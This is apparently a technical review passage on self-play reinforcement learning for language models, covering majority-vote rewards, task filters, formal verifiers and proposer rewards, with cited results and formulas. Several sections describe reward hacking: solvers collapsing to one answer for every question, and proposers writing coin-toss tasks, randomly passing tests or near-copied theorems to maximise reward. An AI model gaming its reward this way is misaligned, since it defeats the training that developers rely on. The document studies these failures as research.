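Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL reward the solver only when running a program confirms its answer, which makes the reward grounded. Many reasoning tasks have no such check, because nobody has recorded the answer and no program can compute it. Some systems instead reward the solver for giving the same answer as in its other attempts (an agreement reward). A developer must also decide which self-made tasks the solver may train on, and in at least one experiment that decision mattered more than the choice of reward.

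### How agreement reinforces a mistake

Suppose the solver must predict what the second-largest function returns for [3, 8, 8]. The function removes duplicates, so the right answer is 3, but the solver tends to overlook that step. Of its 16 attempts, nine answer 8, four answer 3 and three give other answers, all different. One form of agreement reward scores each attempt by the share of the 16 that gave the same answer.

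| Answer | Attempts | Agreement reward | Advantage from agreement | Advantage from a grounded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (wrong) | 9 | 0.56 | +0.84 | −0.58 |
| 3 (right) | 4 | 0.25 | −0.69 | +1.73 |
| Three other wrong answers | 1 each | 0.06 | −1.61 | −0.58 |

The average agreement reward is 0.39, so GRPO makes the wrong answer more probable and the right one less probable. The next group of attempts will probably contain more 8s, which then get an even higher reward. The more common version takes a majority vote, giving a reward of 1 to the most common answer and 0 to all others, and it also makes the 8 more probable.

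If nine attempts had been right and four had shared a mistake, the same arithmetic would have strengthened the right answer. Rewarding agreement therefore helps on tasks where the model's most common answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two errors in the vote. A small sample can favour an answer that isn't the model's most probable one, and sampling more attempts reduces that risk. But the most probable answer can itself be wrong, which more attempts don't fix and a system generally can't detect without outside information.

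### Gains from majority votes

Even so, training on votes can produce large gains. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without using its answers. Each question was put to a vote among 64 attempts, and 32 of those attempts were used for training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 26.8% to 35.0%. After training, a single attempt by the Qwen model was more accurate than a vote among 64 attempts had been before, so the model did more than learn to repeat its old votes.

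Some of the gain probably came from the model finishing more of its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, but 36.3% of the medium ones. A lack of knowledge alone is unlikely to explain why it did worse on easier problems. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072, so many may have been cut off before they reached an answer. After training, its responses to these problems averaged 624 tokens, and it solved 71.2% of them.

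Zuo and colleagues also found that the rewards were more accurate than the votes. At the start of training, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the AIME problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up just 16.6% of attempts, and a wrong answer that differs from the majority answer correctly gets 0 even when the majority answer is also wrong. The 92% figure makes the training signal look better than it is, though. If three of 16 attempts share a wrong answer, one is right and the other twelve give different wrong answers, then twelve of the 16 rewards are correct, but the only answer rewarded is wrong.

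R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *R-Zero*, extends voting to self-play. It starts with two copies of one model and trains them separately as proposer and solver. The proposer writes questions, and the solver's majority answers serve as the labels. *Learning What to Practice*, a later paper that builds on R-Zero, gives the main part of the proposer's reward as

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

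where p is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, *Learning What to Practice* (2026) explains. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree. In the example above, the proposer would earn 0.875 for a question that the solver's majority gets wrong.

R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points on maths benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning, but its self-made labels became less accurate each round. This is probably because the solver's answers agree more often as it improves, so the proposer has to write harder questions to keep agreement near one half, and the majority answer is wrong more often on harder questions. By contrast, *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method that selects from existing unlabelled questions. Its labels became more accurate over three rounds, even as it moved on to harder questions.

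### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Training on votes helps even when many of the votes are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training update combines the attempts at many questions. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own attempts caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Wrong votes that push the model in unrelated directions mostly cancel out, while correct votes push it in a shared direction and add up.

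In their first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. They calculated that the update from the whole batch still made right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

To test the explanation, they compared the direction of the update from each faulty reward with the direction of the update from correct answers. In the table, 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite direction. The values are estimates, so they can slightly exceed 1.

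| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Share of rewards that are wrong | Similarity to the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct rewards, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct rewards, flipped by a rule about length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Correct rewards, flipped by a rule about length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct rewards, flipped by a rule about length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

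The rule penalised the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. When about a fifth of the rewards were wrong, random errors left the direction intact, but errors that followed the rule mostly destroyed it. A model that overlooks duplicates in every function also makes systematic errors, and self-play may produce more of them if the proposer keeps writing similar programs.

The result applies to single updates, and small differences build up over many updates. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answers on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when the reward was based on votes, and to 84.5% when it was based on correct answers. The runs were short, and problems with agreement rewards tend to appear later in training.

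### Sharpening and collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes for much longer. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on correct answers. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 maths problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while the agreement reward jumped. The model had begun to produce almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question.

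This is reward hacking, because a model that always gives the same answer earns the highest possible reward for agreeing with itself, whatever the question. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on votes reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its final answer. How soon this happens depends on the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in maths, stayed stable in long training on votes, and only on maths problems.

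He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe such training as sharpening: it makes the model more certain of what it already believes. Suppose the majority answer to a question has probability p, and a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its previous version. The best the model can do in one round is to move to a probability p′ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

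With β = 1, an answer that starts at 0.56 would go to 0.78, then 0.90, then 0.96. Each actual update moves only part of the way. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a wrong majority grows as fast as a right one.

The theory assumes that the majority answer to a question never changes, which is roughly true when the model trains on that question alone. He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems separately, using its confidence as the reward, and its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. But training on single problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers also led the model to solve two problems it hadn't practised. Sharpening describes what happens to one question in isolation, but the cancelling of errors explains how other questions can still improve the model.

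They also compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and accuracy rose and then fell with every one. With majority voting the decline was among the slowest, but even with the most stable settings the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding certainty about each token led to repetition.

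Over 600 steps of training on majority votes, the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Its scores on two maths contests improved even when the majority was wrong on almost all of the 32 training problems. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. Votes are therefore better suited to adapting a model to a particular set of questions than to self-play, which keeps supplying new tasks.

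Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They checked accuracy on 1% of the DAPO problems, for which they used the correct answers, and stopped at the peak. That point was also close to the best one for the other test sets.
- **Fixed labels.** They took all the votes from the original model before training. This made training more stable and gave similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that labels from a frozen model produced much less of the correct update than votes from the current one.
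- **Easier problems.** They kept the third of the problems on which the model agreed with itself most. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data, and choosing the problems required no correct answers.

The time to collapse can also help in choosing a model. Across seven models, He and colleagues found that those that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match those that correct answers would give, so measuring it requires correct answers.

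### Admitting only tasks that run

The maths experiments used questions that people had written. In self-play, a model writes the tasks, so they may be broken. *Survive or Collapse*, from May 2026, tested the task filter and the reward separately, using Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver predicted the output, as in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks.

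The filter admitted a task only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, the system admitted every task it could parse. The solver's reward was either based on the program's output or equal to the share of its 16 attempts that agreed. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, and the system judged failure against either the real output or the proposer's claimed output. The table shows the final accuracy *Survive or Collapse* reports on Python and on an artificial language.

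| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer scored against | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Grounded | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Its own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Grounded | Its own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.2% | 38% |
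| Off | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

On Python, the outcome depended on the filter. Accuracy reached at least 67% under all three reward combinations tested with it and fell below 1% under all four tested without it. The results split the same way on predicting inputs and writing code, which the models hadn't been trained to do.

In the runs without a filter, solvers rewarded for agreement settled on shared answers that had nothing to do with the program. Within about 200 steps, their agreement reward was close to 1 and their accuracy close to 0. Broken tasks make this easier because they have no right answer to compete with the shared one. Bad tasks also earned higher rewards than good ones, so the reward did not limit their influence.

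Solvers with a grounded reward failed because the answers were unreliable. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on Python's internal ordering, on how decimals were displayed or on side effects. A solver could understand such a program perfectly and still get no reward. This explains why the model stopped learning, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell so far below the original 14%.

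The artificial language was designed to separate these explanations. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. The model had never seen the language in pretraining, so habits learned there couldn't affect the outcome. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement got much worse, while those with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy. A grounded reward prevented collapse by itself in a language without ambiguous outputs, so the paper's claim that no reward is enough without a filter applies to Python but not to this language.

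The control is less informative about learning because the test had 150 problems. Each score therefore has a standard error of about 4 points, and the gains of 7 to 10 points with the filter on could be partly due to chance.

Surprisingly, without the filter, agreement training collapsed faster when the proposer was scored against real outputs than against its own claims. *Survive or Collapse* attributes this to the proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver reached a false consensus sooner. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the observation that ambiguous tasks are the easiest to agree on. The finding also comes from comparing just two runs, both of which ended near zero, so it is a weak basis for a developer's decisions.

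### Why valid tasks may not be enough

The paper concludes that a strict filter is enough for stability, whatever the reward. The maths experiments give reason to doubt this, because models trained on votes collapsed even though all the questions were valid.

This may be because the self-play runs were too short. They lasted up to 700 steps with eight solver tasks per step, or at most 5,600 tasks. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, and their model's accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The penalty that keeps the model close to its original version was also ten times as strong in the self-play runs. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a longer run with the filter on might have collapsed as well.

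Output prediction is also an unusually favourable case, because a valid program has a single correct output and the model's mistakes may be scattered enough to cancel out. The experiment used only one 4-billion-parameter model and didn't include tasks in which the solver had to write code. In those tasks, a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing.

### How many bad tasks the loop can tolerate

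A filter will sometimes make mistakes, so the researchers also tested one that admitted every valid task and a fixed share of the invalid ones, ranging from 0% to 100% across runs. These runs used the agreement reward and scored the proposer against its own claims. The overall score averages output prediction with easier and less closely related tasks.

| Invalid tasks admitted | Output prediction | Overall score | Overall score before training |
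|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% | 61.9% | about 31% |
| 20% | 65.1% | above its starting level | about 31% |
| 40% | 0.4% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| 70% | collapsed | 30.5% | 31.6% |

Somewhere between 20% and 40%, the model lost almost all its ability to predict outputs. This was hard to see in the overall score because the model still did about as well as before on the other tasks. A developer who compared 32.9% only with the starting score would have seen a small improvement and missed how far it was below the 61.9% from the strict filter.

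The problem was visible earlier in the training records. At a leak of only 5%, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed.

The 20% figure isn't a safe limit for other systems. It is the share of invalid tasks that get through, not their share of the training tasks. If a fraction f of the proposer's tasks is invalid and the filter admits a fraction ε of those, the share of bad tasks among those admitted is

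$$\frac{\varepsilon f}{\varepsilon f + 1 - f}$$

If a filter accepts every valid task and 20% of invalid ones, invalid tasks make up 17% of the accepted tasks when half of the proposals are invalid, and 64% when 90% are.

The timing of invalid tasks may matter too. In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let in 5% of invalid tasks. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% under the strict filter. Letting in 5% from the start had lowered accuracy by less than one point. Either invalid tasks do more harm when they enter late or results vary a lot between runs, and both are reasons to keep the filter strict.

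Letting in more tasks didn't help the model learn for longer, either. Progress slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440, by which time fewer than 1% of new proposals entered training. The paper attributes this shortage mainly to task difficulty rather than to the filter.

### Formal verification as the strictest check

Running a program twice shows that a task has a stable answer. Formal verification can show that a solution is right for every input the task allows. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-play loop built around Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs. The proposer writes a specification of the permitted inputs and what must be true of the output. The solver writes a program with the proof steps that Verus needs, and Verus accepts or rejects it.

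Verus is sound but not complete, meaning that it never accepts a program that violates the specification but sometimes rejects one that satisfies it. Training with GRPO would penalize the solver for these correct but rejected programs. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the solver only on accepted solutions, keeping at most one per specification. They left the proposer's weights unchanged and showed the proposer examples labelled with the current solver's success rate.

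The loop improved Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's pass@1 by up to 9.6 times over the baselines, as the table shows. "Own specifications" means the loop started from the benchmark's specifications without their solutions. "Other specifications" means it started from a separate set of 274 specifications, so it had not seen the benchmark.

| Method | MBPP, own specifications | MBPP, other specifications | HumanEval, other specifications |
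|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with worked examples (AlphaVerus) | 6.5% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Training on accepted solutions, no new tasks | 3.8% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | 36.8% | 25.3% | 16.2% |

The 9.6 is 36.8% divided by 3.8%, and the 3.8% baseline was weaker than prompting alone. This version of MBPP has only 78 problems, which left the baseline with very little to train on. On unseen problems, self-play scored 2.3 times as high on MBPP and 1.5 times as high on HumanEval as training without new tasks. These are still large gains for a day of training on eight GPUs. When the loop started from MBPP's own specifications, pass@1 on MBPP rose from 22.3% to 44.3% as the number of proposed tasks per round increased from 1,000 to 32,000.

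Wilf and colleagues also trained the solver on all its solutions, whether or not Verus accepted them. Pass@1 on unseen MBPP problems fell from 25.3% to 11.3%. In a separate test, they stopped filtering out invalid specifications, which made up more than half of all specifications. This doubled the compute needed to generate solutions but didn't affect performance, because no solution to an invalid specification can pass.

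That result complements *Survive or Collapse*. The task filter is essential when the solver can earn rewards on a broken task; otherwise, it only saves computation. The specification remains the weak point. For example, if it requires only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

### How many wrong verdicts the loop can tolerate

Most developers can't verify their programs formally and have to use tests, which make mistakes. Research on fixed sets of tasks suggests that training can tolerate many of them. *Survive or Collapse* cites two such papers from 2026. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that training with up to 15% wrong verdicts achieved most of the gain from a perfect verifier. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on

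$$J = u - v$$

where u is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and v the share of wrong ones. If J is positive, right answers earn more on average and the model can learn. If J is negative, training makes the model worse.

The analysis by Wilson and colleagues leads to the same threshold for random errors. If the verifier gives the opposite verdict with probability ε, then u is 1 − ε, v is ε and J is 1 − 2ε. They show that such errors multiply the average update by exactly 1 − 2ε. If 15% of the verdicts are wrong, the average update still points in the right direction but is 70% as large.

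Self-play appears much less tolerant of verifier errors. *Survive or Collapse* treats its filter as the verifier, so a 40% leak gives J = 0.6. The model collapsed even though this is far above zero. The paper's explanation is that bad tasks affect the proposer, which then writes more of them.

That explanation is plausible, but the two results measure different things. The noise in the self-play experiment was bad tasks, not wrong verdicts on good ones. The solver's reward in those runs also came from agreement, so no verifier judged its answers. To find out how many wrong verdicts self-play can tolerate, researchers would have to keep the filter strict, use a grounded reward and reverse a known share of the verdicts.

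The pattern of the errors probably matters more than their number. For example, tests that a model wrote for its own code can repeat the model's misreadings. These errors resemble the rule-based flips, which did serious damage at a rate of 10%. A developer who measures a verifier's error rate should also read a sample of its mistakes to check whether they share a cause.

### Which reward and filter to use

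A grounded reward is the better choice for tasks whose answers can be confirmed by running a program. Rewarding agreement instead saves almost no work, because the filter has to run the program anyway, and it led to scores 4 points lower even in the stable runs. The filter should include at least Absolute Zero's checks for programs that crash or whose output changes between runs.

Agreement among the model's own answers is worth considering as a reward only when no outside check exists. A developer who uses it should keep the tasks on which most of the answers agree, limit the length of training and set aside a small sample with known answers. If agreement rises while accuracy on that sample stalls or falls, training should stop. Identical answers to unrelated questions are a late sign of the same problem. Scoring each type of task separately also helps, since the average can stay level while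 the model loses one skill.

Even with a sound verifier and a strict filter, a proposer can pass every check with tasks that are valid and correctly scored but useless as practice.

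## Keeping the task proposer useful

Most self-play systems reward the proposer for tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time, but such tasks aren't always worth practising. For example, a solver asked to predict fair coin tosses will be right about half the time, and practice won't improve that.

### How a proposer can score without teaching

An appendix to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* works out the best strategy for a very capable proposer. With eight attempts per task, the paper puts the solve rate that maximizes the proposer's reward at around 0.2. The exact figure is 0.26, the same as for Absolute Zero, but any rate between 0.2 and 0.3 earns over 90% of the maximum.

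The proposer can hold the solver at that level by making success partly random. If it controls the tests, it can write a test that passes a quarter of the time. Requiring repeatable results doesn't prevent this, because the test can compute its "random" number from the text of the solver's code. The same code then always gets the same result, while each of eight different repairs gets its own random number. If the original code has to pass, the proposer can write the test to make an exception for it. If the proposer can't change the tests, it can hide a random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the codebase so that the solver can't find it.

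Absolute Zero's abduction tasks allow a similar trick. Suppose a program puts its input through thousands of arithmetic steps and returns 0, 1, 2 or 3. The solver can't run the program, so any input it suggests has about a one-in-four chance of producing the required output. The task passes every check and earns close to the highest expected reward, but the solver learns nothing from it.

A more straightforward strategy for the proposer is to adjust one narrow kind of difficulty, such as the length of the multiplications in the earlier example. It can also chain tasks together so that the solver succeeds only if it gets every part right. If the solver gets each part right 70% of the time, it solves a chain of four 24% of the time. When the solver improves, the proposer can add a fifth part to bring the solve rate back down.

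A task proposer can get its highest reward by setting tasks that amount to a coin toss. The solver can't improve its own reward on these tasks, and the proposer loses nothing when the solver stops learning, so neither can increase its reward by changing. Chess has no such strategy, because each player can exploit any weakness in the other.

The paper recommends grounding the tasks in real code, stopping early, and keeping the proposer close to its behavior when it was only following its prompt. The proposer can still learn to pass the validity checks and to judge difficulty roughly. The paper also advises against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued exposure to human language, because models that communicate only with each other can drift into language that people don't understand.

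This analysis is theoretical, and the paper notes that even a superintelligent proposer might not find the random-test strategy if it didn't know what setting it was in. Drift towards narrow or artificial tasks is the more practical worry, and it has appeared in long training runs.

### Adding a judge of task quality

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this drift in formal mathematics. They tried to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible in Lean, starting from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the solver attempts every theorem eight times. For each theorem still unproved, the proposer writes a simpler related one, and the solver attempts that too. Lean checks all the proofs.

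Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third copy of the model as a judge, which they call the Guide. It scores each invented theorem for its relevance to the unproved one (0 to 5), the complexity of its conclusion (0 to 4) and whether it has redundant premises (0 or 1):

$$r_{\text{guide}} = \max(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy}))$$

A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the score to zero. The reward is this score multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, so a hard but irrelevant theorem gets a small reward. The reward is zero if no attempt succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in its batch.

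Without the Guide, over 80% of the invented theorems eventually had either-or conclusions, compared with under 10% of the original theorems. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. An either-or statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so the proposer could probably make a theorem harder just by adding parts for the solver to search through. The solver got more usable training problems without the Guide than with it, but proved fewer of the original theorems.

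Bailey and colleagues estimated each method's limit by fitting a curve to the share of theorems proved so far and extrapolating it. The estimated limit was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The limit with the Guide was 7% higher than with plain reinforcement learning on the original theorems. When they refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the limit had a standard deviation of 1.1%, so the Guide's 1.6-point contribution to the limit is uncertain, although the run with the Guide led throughout training.

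Most of self-play's advantage over plain reinforcement learning seems to come from showing the proposer an unproved theorem. When the researchers removed both that theorem and the Guide, self-play did no better than plain reinforcement learning. Self-play with an untrained proposer that saw the theorems did better than plain reinforcement learning, but worse than self-play with a proposer trained without the Guide. The solver soon learned to prove most of what the untrained proposer wrote.

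After 200 rounds, the 7B model had proved more of the theorems than the 671B version of the same model did in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the smaller model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes. Lean checked the proofs, so they are valid, but the result doesn't show that the smaller model would do better on new theorems.

The Guide is the same base model as the proposer and solver, fine-tuned on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so that it would use the right output format. It also depended on human judgment. During a long trial run, the researchers read the invented theorems, looked for flaws and revised the Guide's prompt to penalise them. The final prompt lists either-or conclusions with unrelated parts as a fault. The experiment shows that a model can penalise a flaw that people have already noticed, but not that it would notice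 a new one. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will require training the Guide too.

### Steering by hard real problems

GASP, a method Jana and colleagues built on Absolute Zero, applies the same idea to programming. It steers the proposer with 146 LiveCodeBench problems, called goalposts. The model had failed each of these in all 100 attempts at every stage of several ordinary reinforcement learning runs. The proposer sees a goalpost and writes an easier version, called a lemma. It then sees only the lemma and writes a harder version of that, called a lift.

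In one example, the goalpost problem is to find how far a man in iron armour can move through a grid containing magnets. The lemma problem is to find the largest connected open area in a maze, and the lift adds diagonal connections.

With p as the solve rate, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{lemma}} = [4p(1-p)]^5 \quad \text{for } 0.3 \le p \le 0.7$$

$$r_{\text{lift}} = 10p\left(\frac{1-p}{0.9}\right)^9 \quad \text{for } 0.1 \le p \le 0.5$$

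and −0.5 outside those ranges. The lemma reward peaks at a solve rate of 0.5 and the lift reward at 0.1. Both still measure only difficulty. The guidance comes entirely from the prompt, so a proposer that learned to ignore the goalpost would lose no reward.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 216 newer LiveCodeBench problems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 29.7% |
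| Absolute Zero | 17.5% | 31.2% |
| GASP | 18.3% | 33.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on 601 real problems | 18.9% | 33.1% |
| GASP plus the real problems | 19.9% | 34.5% |

GASP's lead over Absolute Zero is clearer at pass@20 than at pass@1. Part of the lead may come from selection, because Jana and colleagues chose the saved version of GASP with the best pass@20 on these same problems but used the one released model for Absolute Zero.

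With GASP, the model also solved 11 of the 146 goalposts in at least one of three runs. One success in 100 attempts counted as solving a goalpost, and the model often solved a goalpost at one point in training but failed it at the next. When the researchers replaced the two steps with a single request for a hard task, pass@20 hardly changed (33.4%), but the model solved only two goalposts. The easier step therefore seems to matter most for problems far beyond the model's current ability.

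GASP rejects tasks that are nearly identical to earlier ones. Without that filter, some runs ended up producing repetitive tasks, and the results varied much more. Even with the filter, the proposer often borrowed a problem's story rather than its underlying idea, or made a task harder just by adding constraints.

### Rewarding the direction of learning

A more direct way to measure usefulness is to train a copy of the solver on a group of tasks and see whether it improves on reference problems. SOAR does this, but it takes a lot of compute. When *CompassPlay* reimplemented it, each step needed 16 short training runs, and 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours. The model also ended below its starting accuracy, but this was a single run of a modified version, so it is weak evidence against the original.

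*CompassPlay* estimates the same benefit without the extra training runs. For any problem with a known solution, one can compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the model's weights would alter its error fastest. Let g be the gradient for a proposed task and g_ref the gradient for a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on the task reduces the error L_ref on the reference problems by about

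$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and the angle brackets for the inner product. This number also grows with the size of g, so a proposer could raise it with tasks that push hard but aim badly. *CompassPlay* therefore rewards only the direction:

$$r = \cos(g, g_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

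The reward is the cosine of the angle between the weight changes produced by the task and by the reference problems. It is 1 if the changes point in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Only tasks that the solver sometimes solves are eligible. In a comparison with one run of each, rewarding the cosine led to scores 2.3 points higher on code and 3.0 points higher on maths than rewarding the inner product.

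In the rerun of Absolute Zero described earlier, this reward led by 1.5 points on code and 2.7 points on maths. The code lead is more reliable because maths scores varied widely between runs. Computing the gradients increased the compute for a run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. At 60 GPU-hours, the two rewards gave nearly equal scores on both subjects, so the benefit appears only in longer training.

The proposer can also hack a reward for usefulness. In a second experiment, on the 3,323 Lean theorems, *CompassPlay* had no outside reference problems. Instead, the proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof supplied the reference gradient. The easiest way to match the gradient was to repeat the theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed, while copying under the difficulty reward had fallen below 1%.

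Multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap in wording with the original theorem, almost eliminated the copying. The corrected reward reached the difficulty reward's final total with 40% fewer GPU-hours, but by the end of training it was only 21 theorems ahead (2,031 to 2,010), with one run of each. A developer who uses such a reward should keep the reference problems out of the proposer's prompt, as *CompassPlay* did in its coding experiment.

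Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed the reference problems as well. Both of their models start from random weights. A generator writes programs in a minimal language, and a learner tries to predict the bytes that the programs output. The researchers considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a generator can make any output hard to predict by mixing in random bytes. They instead reward programs that continue the learner's recent progress:

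$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta L(y;\theta_e),\ P_e \odot (\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor} - \theta_e)\right\rangle\right|$$

Here y is the program's output and θ_e is the learner's weights at round e. The difference in parentheses is the change in the weights since the halfway point, and P_e rescales each weight using the optimizer's record of past updates. Output that the learner has mastered produces almost no gradient, and the gradient from random bytes points in no consistent direction, so both get little reward. Output that would reverse recent progress gets as much reward as output that extends it, because the formula takes an absolute value. Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several on a small scale.

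The learner's predictions of real text, images and audio improved steadily with more self-play, and much faster than when the programs came from a fixed random distribution. On text and code, however, training on sequences from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the tests measured prediction of existing code rather than the ability to write programs. The reward is an interesting idea for coding self-play, but this experiment is not evidence that it works there. Unlike *CompassPlay*, the reward also lets a model keep progressing in a direction that is no use for programming.

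### Measuring what is left to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contains more structure that the model can learn. A file of zeros has almost no structure, and a file of random bytes has none that a model could reuse. To estimate the learnable part, they train a model on the tasks and add up how much easier each token becomes to predict:

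$$\sum_i \log\frac{P_M(Z_i)}{P_i(Z_i)}$$

Here P_i(Z_i) is the probability the model assigned to token Z_i just before training on it, and P_M(Z_i) is the probability it assigns once training is finished. The result depends on the model, because a pattern that a large model can learn may be effectively random for a small one.

In small experiments with Absolute Zero's three task types, induction tasks contained the most learnable information. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising. Cowsik and colleagues found that the same quantity rose steadily as the generator trained in their much smaller system, so the fluctuation isn't inevitable.

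Liu and colleagues propose three remedies. The proposer and verifier should improve along with the solver, the model's size or reasoning time should grow as the tasks get richer, and the system should look for outside material that addresses the solver's failures. Their experiments don't test any of these. They acknowledge that learnable information isn't always useful for the task, so measuring it can't replace measuring accuracy.

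### Why the loops stop improving

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero, for 15 rounds on maths with Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell with every method. In the run they studied most closely, based on R-Zero, pass@1 fell from 43.0% in round 4 to 28.9% in round 15, and pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%. The number of different correct solutions per problem fell by almost half.

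They looked for a warning sign by training a small language model on each round's questions and answers and using it to predict the next round's:

$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

D_t is the data from round t, and the bar denotes the small model's average prediction error per token after training on D_{t−1}. A value near zero means the new round's data is much like the last round's. For all six methods, C_t fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The variance of the rewards, the randomness of the model's choices and the variety of its wording gave no clear warning.

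Stopping after C_t had stayed that low for two rounds gave an average final accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Choosing the round with the highest test score would have added only 0.8 points. This stopping rule is most useful to developers who have no held-out problems.

C_t measures novelty, whether or not the new material is learnable, although Wang and colleagues call it "learnable information gain". A round full of random bytes would score very high. A low value is therefore a reason for concern, but the tasks may not be useful even when the value is high.

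These results suggest that many loops run out of new tasks. When Wang and colleagues added outside problems after the stopping point, the maths average rose by another 2.1 points. The untrained proposer in the Lean experiment also ran short of new tasks, as did the rerun of Self-play SWE-RL on a fixed set of repositories. In R-Zero, however, wrong majority answers may also contribute to the decline, so its curve doesn't show how much of the decline comes from a shortage of new tasks.

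Degeneration of the proposer is a separate problem, seen most clearly in the either-or theorems. But removing the Guide lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6 points, so degeneration explains little of the plateau in that experiment.

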